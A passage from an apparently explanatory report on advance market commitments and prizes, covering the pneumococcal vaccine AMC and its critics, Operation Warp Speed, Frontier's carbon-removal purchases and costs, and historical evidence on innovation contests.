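All these estimates of lives saved compare vaccination with no vaccination. To measure the AMC's effect, we would need to know how many children would have received the vaccine without it, and Kremer and colleagues say nobody knows this. Without the AMC, companies might still have finished the vaccines and Gavi might still have bought them, perhaps later or at a different price.

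A rough way to judge the AMC's effect is to compare pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a severe form of diarrhoea. Gavi helped countries buy rotavirus vaccine over roughly the same years, but without an AMC. The comparison divides each vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage in the whole world, and follows this ratio from the year the vaccine was introduced. A ratio of one means that poor countries have caught up with the world average. Pneumococcal vaccine reached that point almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine.

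They then estimated how many children would have missed out if pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine. For each year after introduction, the calculation is

missed children = (P − R) × W × N

where P and R are the ratios for pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccine, W is world coverage of pneumococcal vaccine, and N is the number of infants in Gavi countries. If P were 0.9, R 0.4, W 40% and N 80 million, for example, 16 million children would have missed out that year. With the real figures, the total over nine years was 67 million children. At three doses per child and an estimated 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the loss would have been more than 12 million healthy years.

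If the AMC caused that whole gain, the $1.5 billion pledge bought each healthy year for about $125, not counting the rest of the price of the doses. If it caused only a tenth of the gain, each healthy year cost about $1,250. That is still below $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries when the AMC began, which is the World Health Organization's limit for calling a health programme highly cost-effective. Kremer and colleagues therefore think the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped things up. But the limit is generous. They also consider other uses of the money that would save a healthy year for $150, and the AMC would need to have caused most of the gain to be as cost-effective as those.

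The comparison can't separate the AMC's effect from the effects of other differences between the two vaccines. Snyder and colleagues had warned in 2011 that rotavirus vaccine was a poor match, because funders had changed their priorities and people had worried about its safety in developing countries. Either problem could have slowed it down. Pneumococcal vaccine also had help from other programmes that started at about the same time. Above all, the AMC brought in a lot of extra money, and the comparison can't rule out that Gavi might have achieved as much by spending the same $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases.

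An older comparison has the same weakness. Wyeth's seven-strain vaccine took nine years to get from rich countries to the first Gavi country, while the ten- and thirteen-strain vaccines arrived almost immediately. But donors had put far less money into spreading the seven-strain vaccine.

The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked three people to evaluate the paper by Kremer and colleagues. All three were positive but saw gaps. Manheim (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Advance Market Commitments"*, wanted more discussion of alternatives for distant products, including approaches that are neither push nor pull. Dan Tortorice asked for estimates using other comparisons. Joel Tan tried several other vaccines and found the result fairly robust.

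The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* compares pneumococcal vaccine with three others. Over twelve years, average coverage in Gavi countries was 49% for pneumococcal vaccine, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Using all three other vaccines as the comparison, instead of rotavirus alone, changes the estimated effect of the AMC by only about one percentage point. This makes it less likely that Kremer and colleagues picked a comparison vaccine with unusually slow uptake. But HPV vaccine is harder to deliver because it goes to older children, and the yellow fever data are poor. None of the three shows what a similar amount of money would have done without an AMC.

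Tan also thought the estimate of 12 million healthy years was probably too high. It relies on an old estimate of how much harm the disease does, and that harm had been falling in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. But it also leaves out any benefit from developing the vaccines sooner. The paper's authors broadly agreed and accepted that readers should treat the numbers with caution.

Gavi's final independent evaluation drew on interviews with 71 experts and comparisons with the rotavirus vaccine, the HPV vaccine and a combined childhood vaccine. It concluded that the AMC gave manufacturers confidence to expand supply, sped up vaccination and thereby probably saved more lives. It added that countries might have wanted the vaccine badly even without an AMC, because the disease was so common. Overall, the AMC probably got more doses to children sooner, but the figure of 67 million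 children who benefited is a guess.

### The critics

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) agrees that the AMC increased supply, but its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that donors overpaid for what they got and chose the wrong disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. MSF argues that an AMC could do little to speed up research that companies had already started before the commitment existed.

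The evidence supports MSF on research. Gavi's final evaluators found no sign that the AMC sped up the vaccines already in development, although it did encourage multi-dose vials, which cut costs and made supply easier to expand. Defenders reply that the donors were mainly paying for production capacity. After the 2007 pledge, but before it signed an AMC contract, GSK opened a $411 million factory in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. GSK may have built the factory because of the pledge, or it might have built it anyway.

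The Serum Institute's vaccine is the invention that the AMC is most likely to have encouraged. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the money held back for later suppliers may have helped attract the company. But *New pneumococcal vaccine from Serum Institute of India achieves WHO prequalification*, published by the non-profit health organisation PATH, describes more than a decade of joint work by PATH and the company, funded by the Gates Foundation. So the vaccine also had plenty of push funding, and nobody has shown how much the promise of AMC money added.

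MSF also objects that most of the money went to companies that didn't need it. Pfizer and GSK got $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute got 5%. MSF puts Pfizer and GSK's worldwide pneumococcal vaccine sales at $56 billion. The Serum Institute's executive director had long expected that "most of the money would go to big pharma".

The rule for dividing the fund treated every supplier alike. Each got $7.5 million for every million doses a year it promised, and Pfizer and GSK promised far more because they had vaccines ready a decade earlier. UNICEF also reserved money for new suppliers, as MSF wanted. But this defence looks weaker after 2020, when UNICEF contracted for only 10 million doses from the Serum Institute, which could already make 100 million a year. Usher (2020), in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, reports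 that donors moved all the remaining money to a Covid-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed. Based on the contract figures, they moved $187.5 million, more than twice what the Serum Institute received.

The most serious disagreement is about price. Pfizer and GSK cut their tail prices by only about 17% in ten years, from $3.50 a dose to as little as $2.90, and then the Serum Institute offered $2.00. MSF says the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and might have got both companies to join for less than $3.50. By 2018, Pfizer and GSK had contracts for 1.65 billion doses, so every 50 cents on the tail price came to $825 million. Gavi's final evaluators also found little price competition. The designers had expected a new supplier earlier, and the evaluators partly blamed how the subsidy worked.

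Kremer and colleagues answer that a company may refuse a price well above its manufacturing cost, because it also has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. If offering $2.00 had driven the companies away, children would have gone without the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculated how large that risk had to be for $3.50 to be the better offer. A 1.5% risk was enough if the money saved could have bought a healthy year of life elsewhere for $1,638, but the risk had to be above 25% if a healthy year could have been bought for $150.

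The case for paying $3.50 is therefore strong only if donors couldn't have used the money much better elsewhere. The authors also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90. Donors couldn't have known that in 2009, but they could have asked for more information about costs, as MSF recommends for future AMCs.

Kremer and colleagues think Gavi should have considered dropping the $0.20 that poor countries paid per dose. Even against the $150 alternative, making the vaccine free would have been worthwhile if it had led to 5% more vaccinations. Including India fully from the start could have increased vaccinations by about 53%. Because the vaccine was so close to completion, donors hardly needed the countries' payment as a "kill switch" against useless products.

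MSF also blames the AMC for shortages. UNICEF was short of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access to it. MSF says Pfizer and GSK built only enough capacity for their contracts, which were based on forecasts that were too low. Gavi's evaluators agree that there were shortages, but they describe the forecasts over the whole programme as too optimistic, which made manufacturers less willing to trust the forecasts. Kremer and colleagues reply that rotavirus vaccine had worse shortages. They accept that Gavi could have helped more children by offering contracts for the full amount sooner, but doing so would have conflicted with holding money back for the Serum Institute.

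### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It paid for drug companies' research and promised to buy their vaccines before regulators had authorised them. Its purchase orders totalled $29.2 billion, almost twenty times the pneumococcal fund.

Pfizer's deal paid only for a working vaccine. Other arrangements protected companies if their vaccines failed, which let them start manufacturing while trials were still running. The government also helped with distribution, including sending clinics the supplies they would need to give the injections.

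The pneumococcal AMC set one maximum price for all suppliers. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government agreed a price for each order and cared more about getting a COVID-19 vaccine than about keeping the price down. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, sooner than analysts had expected.

Purchase promises probably helped, but it's hard to tell how much. Companies already knew that the whole world wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, so the government didn't have to create demand as Gavi's donors did. The orders mainly settled who would buy the doses in the United States and how many. Decades of public research had also produced much of the technology, including the tiny fat particles that carry some of the vaccines into cells. The National Institutes of Health spent more than $200 million on research related to Covid-19 vaccines.

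Warp Speed is therefore weak evidence that a larger AMC would have produced new pneumococcal vaccines, but better evidence for combining push and pull funding when delay would do great harm. The US government took on much of the risk that a pure AMC leaves with companies, and accepted that it would pay for some vaccines that nobody could use.

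## Frontier's carbon removal purchases and what they cost

Donors promised to buy pneumococcal vaccines when the vaccines were almost finished. Frontier applied the same idea to carbon removal, an industry that barely existed. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it where it won't escape. In 2022, only a dozen or so companies were working on permanent ways to do it. In April of that year, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey committed $925 million to buying from such companies, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement*.

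### Prepurchases, then offtakes

According to Frontier's guide for sellers, *Apply*, a company whose method works in the laboratory can apply for a prepurchase, an upfront payment that is usually $250,000 to $1.5 million. A company that has tested its method in the real world can apply for an offtake agreement, which usually pays $10–50 million on delivery. The company must be able to deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years and commit to a price.

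A prepurchase can serve as a trial. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, sold Frontier's buyers 1,666 tons of carbon removal in September 2023. By the following May it had delivered the full amount, and Frontier (2024) announced a $58.3 million offtake agreement for another 152,480 tons.

Frontier's first offtake agreement was with Charm Industrial, which heats corn stalks and other plant waste without oxygen to turn some of the carbon into a thick oil, then pumps the oil into deep wells. Charm had removed 6,160 tons this way when Frontier (2023) announced that its buyers would pay $53 million for 112,000 more between 2024 and 2030. The average price is about $470 a ton, including the cost of measuring and checking each ton.

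The price must fall by at least 37% over the life of the contract. It could fall by as much as 75% if Charm expands as planned and governments offer more support. If Charm delivered the same amount every year and the price fell steadily by 37%, the first tons would cost about $580 and the last about $365. Before delivering, Charm must also meet milestones for machine performance, work with local communities and plans for monitoring the wells, according to Frontier's *Charm Industrial*.

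### How this differs from the vaccine commitment

Gavi described one product and offered the same terms to any supplier whose vaccine met the description. Frontier has bought from about 50 companies that use very different methods. Its criteria are broad. For example, a method must store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a plausible path to costing less than $100 a ton and removing more than half a billion tons a year.

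A company can meet all the criteria and still get no contract, because Frontier also judges the company's team, the balance of its own portfolio and whether a purchase would speed up the field. Frontier therefore isn't an AMC by the strict definition. The companies behind it have promised a total sum, but no supplier can claim a share just by meeting written criteria. A start-up deciding whether to begin research still faces the risk that Frontier will choose another supplier.

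In return, Frontier can buy kinds of carbon removal that a fixed specification written in 2022 might have left out. In 2025, for example, its staff became interested in surficial mineralization, which means grinding up alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide. Only a handful of the more than 500 companies they had examined had tried this, so they looked for ways to speed it up.

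Frontier also negotiates each price separately, while Gavi set one ceiling for everybody. Frontier's buyers have no practical use for the carbon removal they buy. A poor country that paid 20 cents for a dose had some reason to refuse a useless vaccine, but a software company gets the same climate claim from a badly measured ton as from a good one, so Frontier's reviewers have to do all the checking. Frontier also has no tail price. The nearest equivalent is an option in Vaulted Deep's contract that lets the buyers purchase later tons at lower prices, but it doesn't help other customers.

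### The record so far

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted for 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal at a total price of $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the contracted amount, and more than two thirds of those deliveries came after November 2025. Buyers will pay most of the $679 million only if suppliers deliver the remaining tons.

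Frontier has since narrowed its aim, and in June 2026 its buyers committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had joined. The other buyers include Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce and H&M Group.

Frontier calls the new fund the Growth AMC. The first fund was meant to get many methods started. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the new one will make about 10–15 larger deals with companies that Frontier thinks could remove carbon on the scale of a billion tons a year. If all $915 million went into these deals, they would average $61–92 million each. Contracts will last eight to ten years, with deliveries as late as 2040, and may cover a large share of a company's output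 so that the company can finance a full-sized plant. Every deal also needs a credible account of which government policy will pay for the removal once the contract ends. Frontier will still fund some early research and prepurchases.

### Have prices fallen?

Frontier's average contract price rose from about $363 a ton before November 2025 to about $415 since then. But the average depends on which removal methods Frontier bought, so it is better to compare deals within each method.

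Direct air capture uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of ordinary air. Frontier (2023) announced its first direct air capture offtakes that November, agreeing to pay two companies $47 million for 72,000 tons, or about $653 a ton. One of them, Heirloom, said its share was $26.6 million for 26,900 tons, or $989 a ton, which leaves about $450 a ton for the other company, CarbonCapture. Fifteen months later, Frontier (2025) agreed to pay a third company, Phlair, $30.6 million for 47,000 tons, or $651 a ton, almost the same as the 2023 average.

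Enhanced weathering means spreading crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with rainwater and carbon dioxide. In the first deal, announced in December 2023, Lithos got about $370 a ton (Frontier, 2023). A year later Terradot agreed to $300 a ton for a project in Brazil, or $27 million for 90,000 tons (Frontier, 2024). Three months after that, Frontier agreed to pay Eion about $419 a ton, more than Lithos or Terradot got (Frontier, 2025).

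Biomass methods store carbon that plants have already absorbed, and their prices fell at first, from Charm's $470 a ton to Vaulted Deep's $382 in May 2024. In December 2024, Frontier paid an average of $270 in two deals, one to capture carbon at paper mills and one to remove it during wastewater treatment (Frontier, 2024). Prices went back up in 2025. The reported figures work out at about $353 a ton for Arbor's contract (Latitude Media), $362 for NULIFE's (Frontier, 2025) and $427 for Reverion's (National Sustainability News, *Frontier to pay Reverion $41m for carbon removal*).

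Prices across the whole market do not appear to be falling either. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, compared average contract prices in 2024 and 2025 for ten newer methods. Seven rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Direct air capture rose from $315 to $593 and enhanced weathering from $303 to $407, while adding alkaline minerals to water fell from $451 to $279. They had only a few public prices, so one unusual contract can change an average a lot.

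None of this proves that costs aren't falling, because nearly every deal is with a different company building its first plant, so the prices don't follow one technology as it matures. Some early sellers may have been too optimistic. The contract price can also be well above the cost. In *Cost Comparisons for Emerging Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies*, Holler and Reichelstein (2026) estimated the price at which a project in the United States would break even after tax credits and sales of by-products. Actual prices for enhanced weathering and for turning biomass into stored oil or charcoal were higher than these estimates. Holler and Reichelstein attributed the difference to scarcity, the risk of non-delivery and the cost of measurement.

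The table sets the prices in Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* beside those modelled costs and Frontier's own forecasts, all per ton.

| Method | Average offtake price | Range of prices | Modelled break-even price | Frontier's forecast at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | $332 | $214–690 | $89–163 | $60–200 |
| Enhanced weathering | $362 | $270–500 | $29–340 | $75–200 |
| Direct air capture | $715 | $394–1,818 | $245–1,076 | $200–300 |
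| Ocean methods | Not given | $238–1,979 | Not modelled | $70–200 |
| Mineralization | Not given | $227–2,515 | Not modelled | $80–120 |

The last column contains predictions about plants that nobody has built, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the purchases worked. Frontier has already revised some of these figures. In January 2026 it told its buyers that surficial mineralization could cost less than $80 a ton, but by June it had raised the estimate to $80–120. The forecast for direct air capture is at least double Frontier's $100 target for every method. Frontier says the technology needs either a big improvement in energy efficiency or customers who will pay extra for removal that is easy to verify.

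Independent estimates vary just as widely. *Costs and Potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) reports upper estimates well over $200 a ton for most methods. It also cautions that studies often can't be compared, because some leave out the cost of building the plant or of measuring the result.

### How much output it would take to reach $100

The learning rate gives a rough idea of how far prices are from Frontier's target. At a learning rate of L, a ton that cost C₀ will, after n doublings of output, cost

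C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ

so the number of doublings needed is n = ln(C/C₀) ÷ ln(1 − L). The table works this out for a fall from $370 to $100. It starts from the 91,837 tons that Frontier's suppliers have delivered and treats them as a single technology. The bill is the cost of buying every further ton along the way at its gradually falling price.

| Learning rate | Doublings | Growth in cumulative output | Cumulative tons needed | Total bill | Years at 40% annual growth |
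|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9 | 58-fold | 5.3 million | $0.7 billion | 12 |
| 15% | 8.0 | 265-fold | 24 million | $3.1 billion | 17 |
| 10% | 12.4 | 5,500-fold | 500 million | $59 billion | 26 |

The growth rate in the last column comes from Carbon Brief, which reports that newer removal methods have been growing by 40% a year. At a 20% learning rate, Frontier's $1.8 billion would be more than enough to bring the price down to $100. At 15%, the money would run out before the price reached $100, and at 10% it would cover only about 3% of the cost of getting there. Whether a purchase fund of this kind succeeds therefore depends largely on the learning rate, and the contracts signed so far are too few and too varied to estimate it from.

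Charm's contract gives one clue about what a supplier was willing to promise. If Charm sold to nobody else, delivering 112,000 tons on top of its first 6,160 would double its total deliveries a little over four times. The promised 37% price cut would then need a learning rate of about 10% per doubling. The hoped-for 75% cut would need about 28%, though government incentives could provide part of that cut. Frontier argues that Charm may learn faster than most suppliers because it makes many small machines, while other methods need a few huge plants.

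The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. Experience with crushed rock does little to make air filters cheaper, so each method needs its own doublings of output. This supports Frontier's decision to concentrate on fewer companies. Direct air capture also starts from a higher price, and going from $715 to $100 takes about 450 times the output even at a 20% learning rate. Some inputs also get more expensive as an industry grows. Fuss and colleagues point out that competition for limited plant waste could raise biomass costs even as experience lowers them.

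### Late deliveries

The 5% delivery figure makes suppliers look further behind schedule than they are, because many contracts haven't started. *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026) describes a contract from October 2026 that runs from 2028 to 2031. Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish heating company, plans to remove 800,000 tons a year starting in 2028, according to Frontier (2024).

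Early suppliers have missed their forecasts badly. Vaulted Deep was due to deliver 18,000 tons in 2024, but all of Frontier's suppliers together delivered only about 10,000 that year. When Lithos signed its deal, Latitude Media reported that the company expected to deliver more than half of its 154,240 tons in the first two years, which would have meant at least 77,000 tons by the end of 2025. By November 2025, Frontier's whole portfolio had delivered about 28,000.

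In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) attributed the delays to slow verification, equipment that performed worse at larger scale and long waits for underground storage. CarbonCapture paused its planned plant in Wyoming because data centres and cryptocurrency miners were competing for the same clean power, according to Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *Demonstration and upscaling*. They estimate that 59% of the demonstration projects due to start in 2025 were running or under construction by early 2026.

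Hannah Bebbington, Frontier's head of deployment, told Latitude Media that her team had expected delays and some outright failures. Frontier's buyers can tolerate delays because a late supplier costs them almost nothing, but the supplier has to cover its wages and loans in the meantime. In 2025, Frontier's suppliers started building plants that could remove 1.4 million tons a year, more than double the capacity they started building in 2024. If those plants work, deliveries will rise to about 60 times their 2025 level.

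Frontier has also chosen methods that are hard to deliver. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members account for 17% of all contracted tons but 90% of delivered ones. Much of the difference is due to biochar, a charcoal that farmers mix into soil, which made up 80% of all deliveries in 2025 and which Frontier doesn't buy. Buying biochar would have delivered tons sooner but done little for newer methods that might one day be much bigger.

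### Dependence on Microsoft

Frontier is the second-largest buyer in the market, after Microsoft. S&P Global puts Microsoft's contracts at more than 36.4 million tons, about 20 times Frontier's. By April 2026, Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of the tons buyers had disclosed, according to Rink.

That month Microsoft staff told several developers that the company was pausing purchases, in one case citing financial reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Three days later Microsoft's chief sustainability officer said that the programme "has not ended", as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a company can honour existing contracts without signing new ones.

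Microsoft has since signed at least one deal. In June it agreed to buy almost 37,000 tons of carbon removal from Alt Carbon, an Indian enhanced weathering company (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). That is about a thousandth of what it had already contracted. In August, Aker Solutions (2026), a Norwegian engineering firm, announced that it would work with Microsoft to get removal projects ready for investment. The announcement mentions potential credits but no purchase. Microsoft is still in the market, but nothing suggests it has returned to buying tens of millions of tons a year.

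Giana Amador, who runs the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, argued in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that the industry would survive. Microsoft had already committed to buying tens of millions of tons, many of which suppliers have yet to deliver. Rink adds that purchases by everyone except Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025. That growth started from almost nothing, however. Frontier counts more than 350 new corporate buyers since 2022, which together have bought almost four million tons. Buyers across the whole market signed contracts for about 30 million tons in 2025 alone.

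Microsoft's size also makes it hard to tell what Frontier caused. There are now hundreds of carbon removal companies, and Frontier was the first offtake customer for five of the seven it signed in 2025, so it probably helped some of them get started. But those companies could also hope to sell to Microsoft, a customer 20 times larger than Frontier, and some could claim American tax credits of up to $180 a ton. Economists could compare pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, but there is no obvious equivalent for carbon removal because the same buyers have been available to every method.

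### Counting the tons

Carbon removal can be harder to measure than vaccine doses, which a nurse can count. Direct air capture is fairly easy to check because the gas goes through a metered pipe. Nobody can directly measure the carbon dioxide that crushed rock absorbs in a field, so enhanced weathering companies take soil samples before and after spreading the rock and estimate the difference. This method is impossible in the ocean, because the water moves and absorbs the gas slowly over a wide area.

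Planetary, a company that adds dissolved alkaline minerals to seawater, has a $31.3 million contract to remove 115,211 tons of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030, or about $272 a ton. According to Frontier (2025), Planetary dissolves the minerals before releasing them, so it knows how much has gone into the water. It then uses sensors and computer models to estimate how much carbon dioxide the sea takes up, so the number of tons Frontier pays for depends partly on modeling.

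Even a perfect meter leaves out the emissions that a project causes. Holler and Reichelstein call these emissions, as a share of the carbon captured, leakage. If a plant captures q tons and its leakage is α, it removes (1 − α) × q tons. In the projects they modelled, α ranged from 1% to 41%. At 41%, a plant that captures 100 tons removes 59, and a price of $300 per captured ton is about $508 per ton removed. A buyer who compares two offers without checking how each company counts could easily choose the more expensive one.

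Frontier credits fewer tons when the measurement is uncertain, and requires offtake suppliers to follow a written protocol. Independent registries for these methods didn't exist in 2022, but they have now verified deliveries from every major method. Johnstone and colleagues still see significant uncertainty about weathering and ocean methods, and little independent testing of how well projects perform. Accurate measurement also adds to the cost of removal. Frontier expects enhanced weathering to replace soil samples with models as it grows, partly because sampling a billion acres isn't feasible. If prices fell because companies measured less, it would be hard to distinguish that from a real saving.

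### Who buys after Frontier

As solar panels got cheaper, they found customers who wanted electricity, but cheaper carbon removal has no similar market because even at $100 a ton the buyer gets only a claim to have helped. Removing a billion tons a year at that price would cost $100 billion annually. Johnstone and colleagues conclude that voluntary demand is probably too small to expand the industry meaningfully.

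Frontier told buyers in a letter that its biggest worry is future demand. It expects governments to supply most of the money, through carbon markets, industrial rules or direct purchases. It thinks this spending must grow from a few billion dollars a year in the mid-2030s to hundreds of billions by 2050. For comparison, governments worldwide now spend about $540 billion a year on farm subsidies.

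Some governments have started to fund carbon removal. Sweden will pay $3.8 billion between 2026 and 2046 to projects that burn biomass and store the carbon, more than twice Frontier's total commitment. It chooses projects through a reverse auction, in which the companies asking for the lowest subsidies win. Germany has set aside about $13 million in its 2026 budget to buy removal credits. In the United States, the future of a large programme for direct air capture is uncertain. Rink expects that policy won't replace Microsoft's demand within the next few years.

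The Growth AMC deals with this by favouring places where a suitable law exists or is likely to pass. That protects Frontier from paying for plants that close when its contracts end, but it also makes the fund's success depend on legislators. Gavi kept buying vaccine at the tail price after the vaccine AMC's subsidy ran out, whereas Frontier has no similar buyer to take over. Frontier's purchases might make a law more likely by showing legislators a working plant and a real price, but a supplier whose contract ends in 2036 will need a government that is already willing to pay.

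## What historical data and experiments show about innovation prizes

Many arguments about prizes start from the British reward for measuring longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but didn't get a final settlement until 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. A single case can't show how well prizes work, because nobody knows what Harrison would have done without the reward. Contests repeated many times are better evidence, since economists can compare years, subjects or groups of entrants.

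### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for new farm machines at its annual shows from 1839. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 inventions that competed over the next hundred years, and 1,986 awards.

The Society announced most prizes a year in advance and tested the machines thoroughly. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. Judges could also withhold prizes. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal offered for a machine that bound cut corn into sheaves, because none of the entries worked well enough. A year later they awarded it to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

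Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into twelve categories and matched them against more than 900,000 British patents. They checked whether a category had more entries and patents in years when it had more prizes. The patent results are most reliable for 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated prizes between groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, because bursts of invention were unlikely to match that cycle by chance. In other years, the Society might have put its prizes where inventors were already busy, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

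| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

The effect was larger for valuable patents. Inventors had to pay £50 by the end of the third year to keep a patent in force, and an additional gold medal was associated with 23% more patents for which inventors paid this fee.

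The prizes clearly attracted entries, but the evidence that they produced inventions is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century. Some of the medal effects between 1856 and 1872 also become uncertain once the researchers account for cash prizes offered at the same time. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years they studied, so the result could depend on a few contests.

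The size of the cash prizes mattered little. On average, a prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine, and in 1848 manufacturers agreed that even winners didn't recover their costs. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entries, but making each prize bigger slightly reduced entries. Brunt and colleagues think that inventors mainly wanted the Society's endorsement, which they could use to sell machines to farmers. A typical show had about 100,000 visitors. A new funder whose medal meant nothing to buyers probably wouldn't get the same response.

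Brunt and colleagues also tested whether prizes just move inventors from one problem to another. Among people who entered or patented repeatedly, they found no significant tendency to switch into categories with prizes. Gold medals were also associated with more patents among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes which machines farmers needed. But some inventors may have held an invention back until its category was next eligible for a prize, and others may have patented a machine they would otherwise have kept secret. In either case, patents would rise in prize years without any extra invention.

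### Judges who rewarded the wrong things

The economic historian Zorina Khan is far more sceptical about prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, she studied the Royal Society of Arts, which offered prizes for inventions in Britain from the 1750s. Areas with more of the Society's prizes tended to have fewer important discoveries later. The Society was hostile to patents, so inventors with the most valuable ideas had good reason to stay away. It eventually called its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for a stronger patent system.

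In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, Khan found that prizes at industrial fairs in nineteenth-century Massachusetts were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Winners were also wealthier and of higher social standing than patent holders in general. Khan concludes that prizes helped people advertise and sell inventions more than they encouraged people to invent.

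This fits the farm machinery evidence better than it first appears, since Brunt and colleagues also attribute much of the effect to advertising. But the agricultural society let inventors enter patented machines, so they could seek both a prize and a patent. It also measured performance in the field, which left its judges less room for taste or favouritism. Established manufacturers complained that its contests encouraged too much competition, which suggests that the judges weren't simply protecting them.

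### How many rivals should a contest have?

Economists have often advised organisers to limit the number of entrants, because each new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning and gives them less reason to work hard. In some models, the ideal number of competitors is two. But a larger contest is more likely to produce an exceptional idea.

Suppose each of 15 entrants has a 5% chance of finding a brilliant solution. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With 20 entrants, it is 64%. Adding the extra five lowers the chance of success only if it discourages people so much that each entrant's chance falls below about 3.8%.

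*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. The site divides them into virtual rooms, each with its own ranking. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and the number varied partly because some who signed up never appeared. This variation let the economists compare rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of rivals, while adjusting for skill. The data covered 9,661 room-level contests across 645 problems.

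The table shows their estimates multiplied by five, which gives the effect of going from 15 competitors to 20. The average score was about 283 points, and the average winning score was 314.

| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in winning score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −23 | −4 |
| Problems from one field | −40 | −27 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −12 | +11 |

Extra rivals lowered the average score for every type of problem. Their effect on the quality of the winning entry depended on whether programmers already knew how to approach the task. In one problem, programmers had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge that reaches a given distance over the edge of a table. This requires only a standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of submissions were correct. In another, they had to calculate the chance of scoring in a basketball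 game, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened that problem, 47 solved it. Bigger contests tended to produce better winning entries on problems that combined fields in this way.

A later study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, used random assignment, which makes the comparison more reliable. It covered 2,775 programmers in 755 contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

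Cash wasn't the main attraction on TopCoder either. Only about a third of these contests offered cash prizes, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance when they did. Programmers also competed for a public rating that employers such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring.

These results support open contests when nobody knows which approach will work. Challenge Works (2026), which promotes the use of prizes, also recommends them for problems with a clear goal and an uncertain route to it. But a TopCoder entrant risks just over an hour of work, and a company that must spend millions of dollars and wait years for a result may be much quicker to give up when rivals appear.

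### The refrigerator and the light bulb

Two American contests aimed to get efficient products into ordinary homes. In the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program, 24 electricity companies offered $30 million for a better refrigerator. The Department of Energy's L Prize offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the standard 60-watt bulb.

| | Refrigerator program | L Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | At least 25% more efficient than the 1993 federal standard, with no ozone-destroying CFC gases | As bright as a 60-watt bulb, using less than 10 watts |
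| Payment | About $120 per refrigerator sold | $10 million in cash |
| Winner | Whirlpool, 1993 | Philips, 2011 |
| Price | $1,200–1,600 expected | About $60 at launch, before discounts |
| Sales | 250,000 planned, final total unknown | Number of bulbs unknown |

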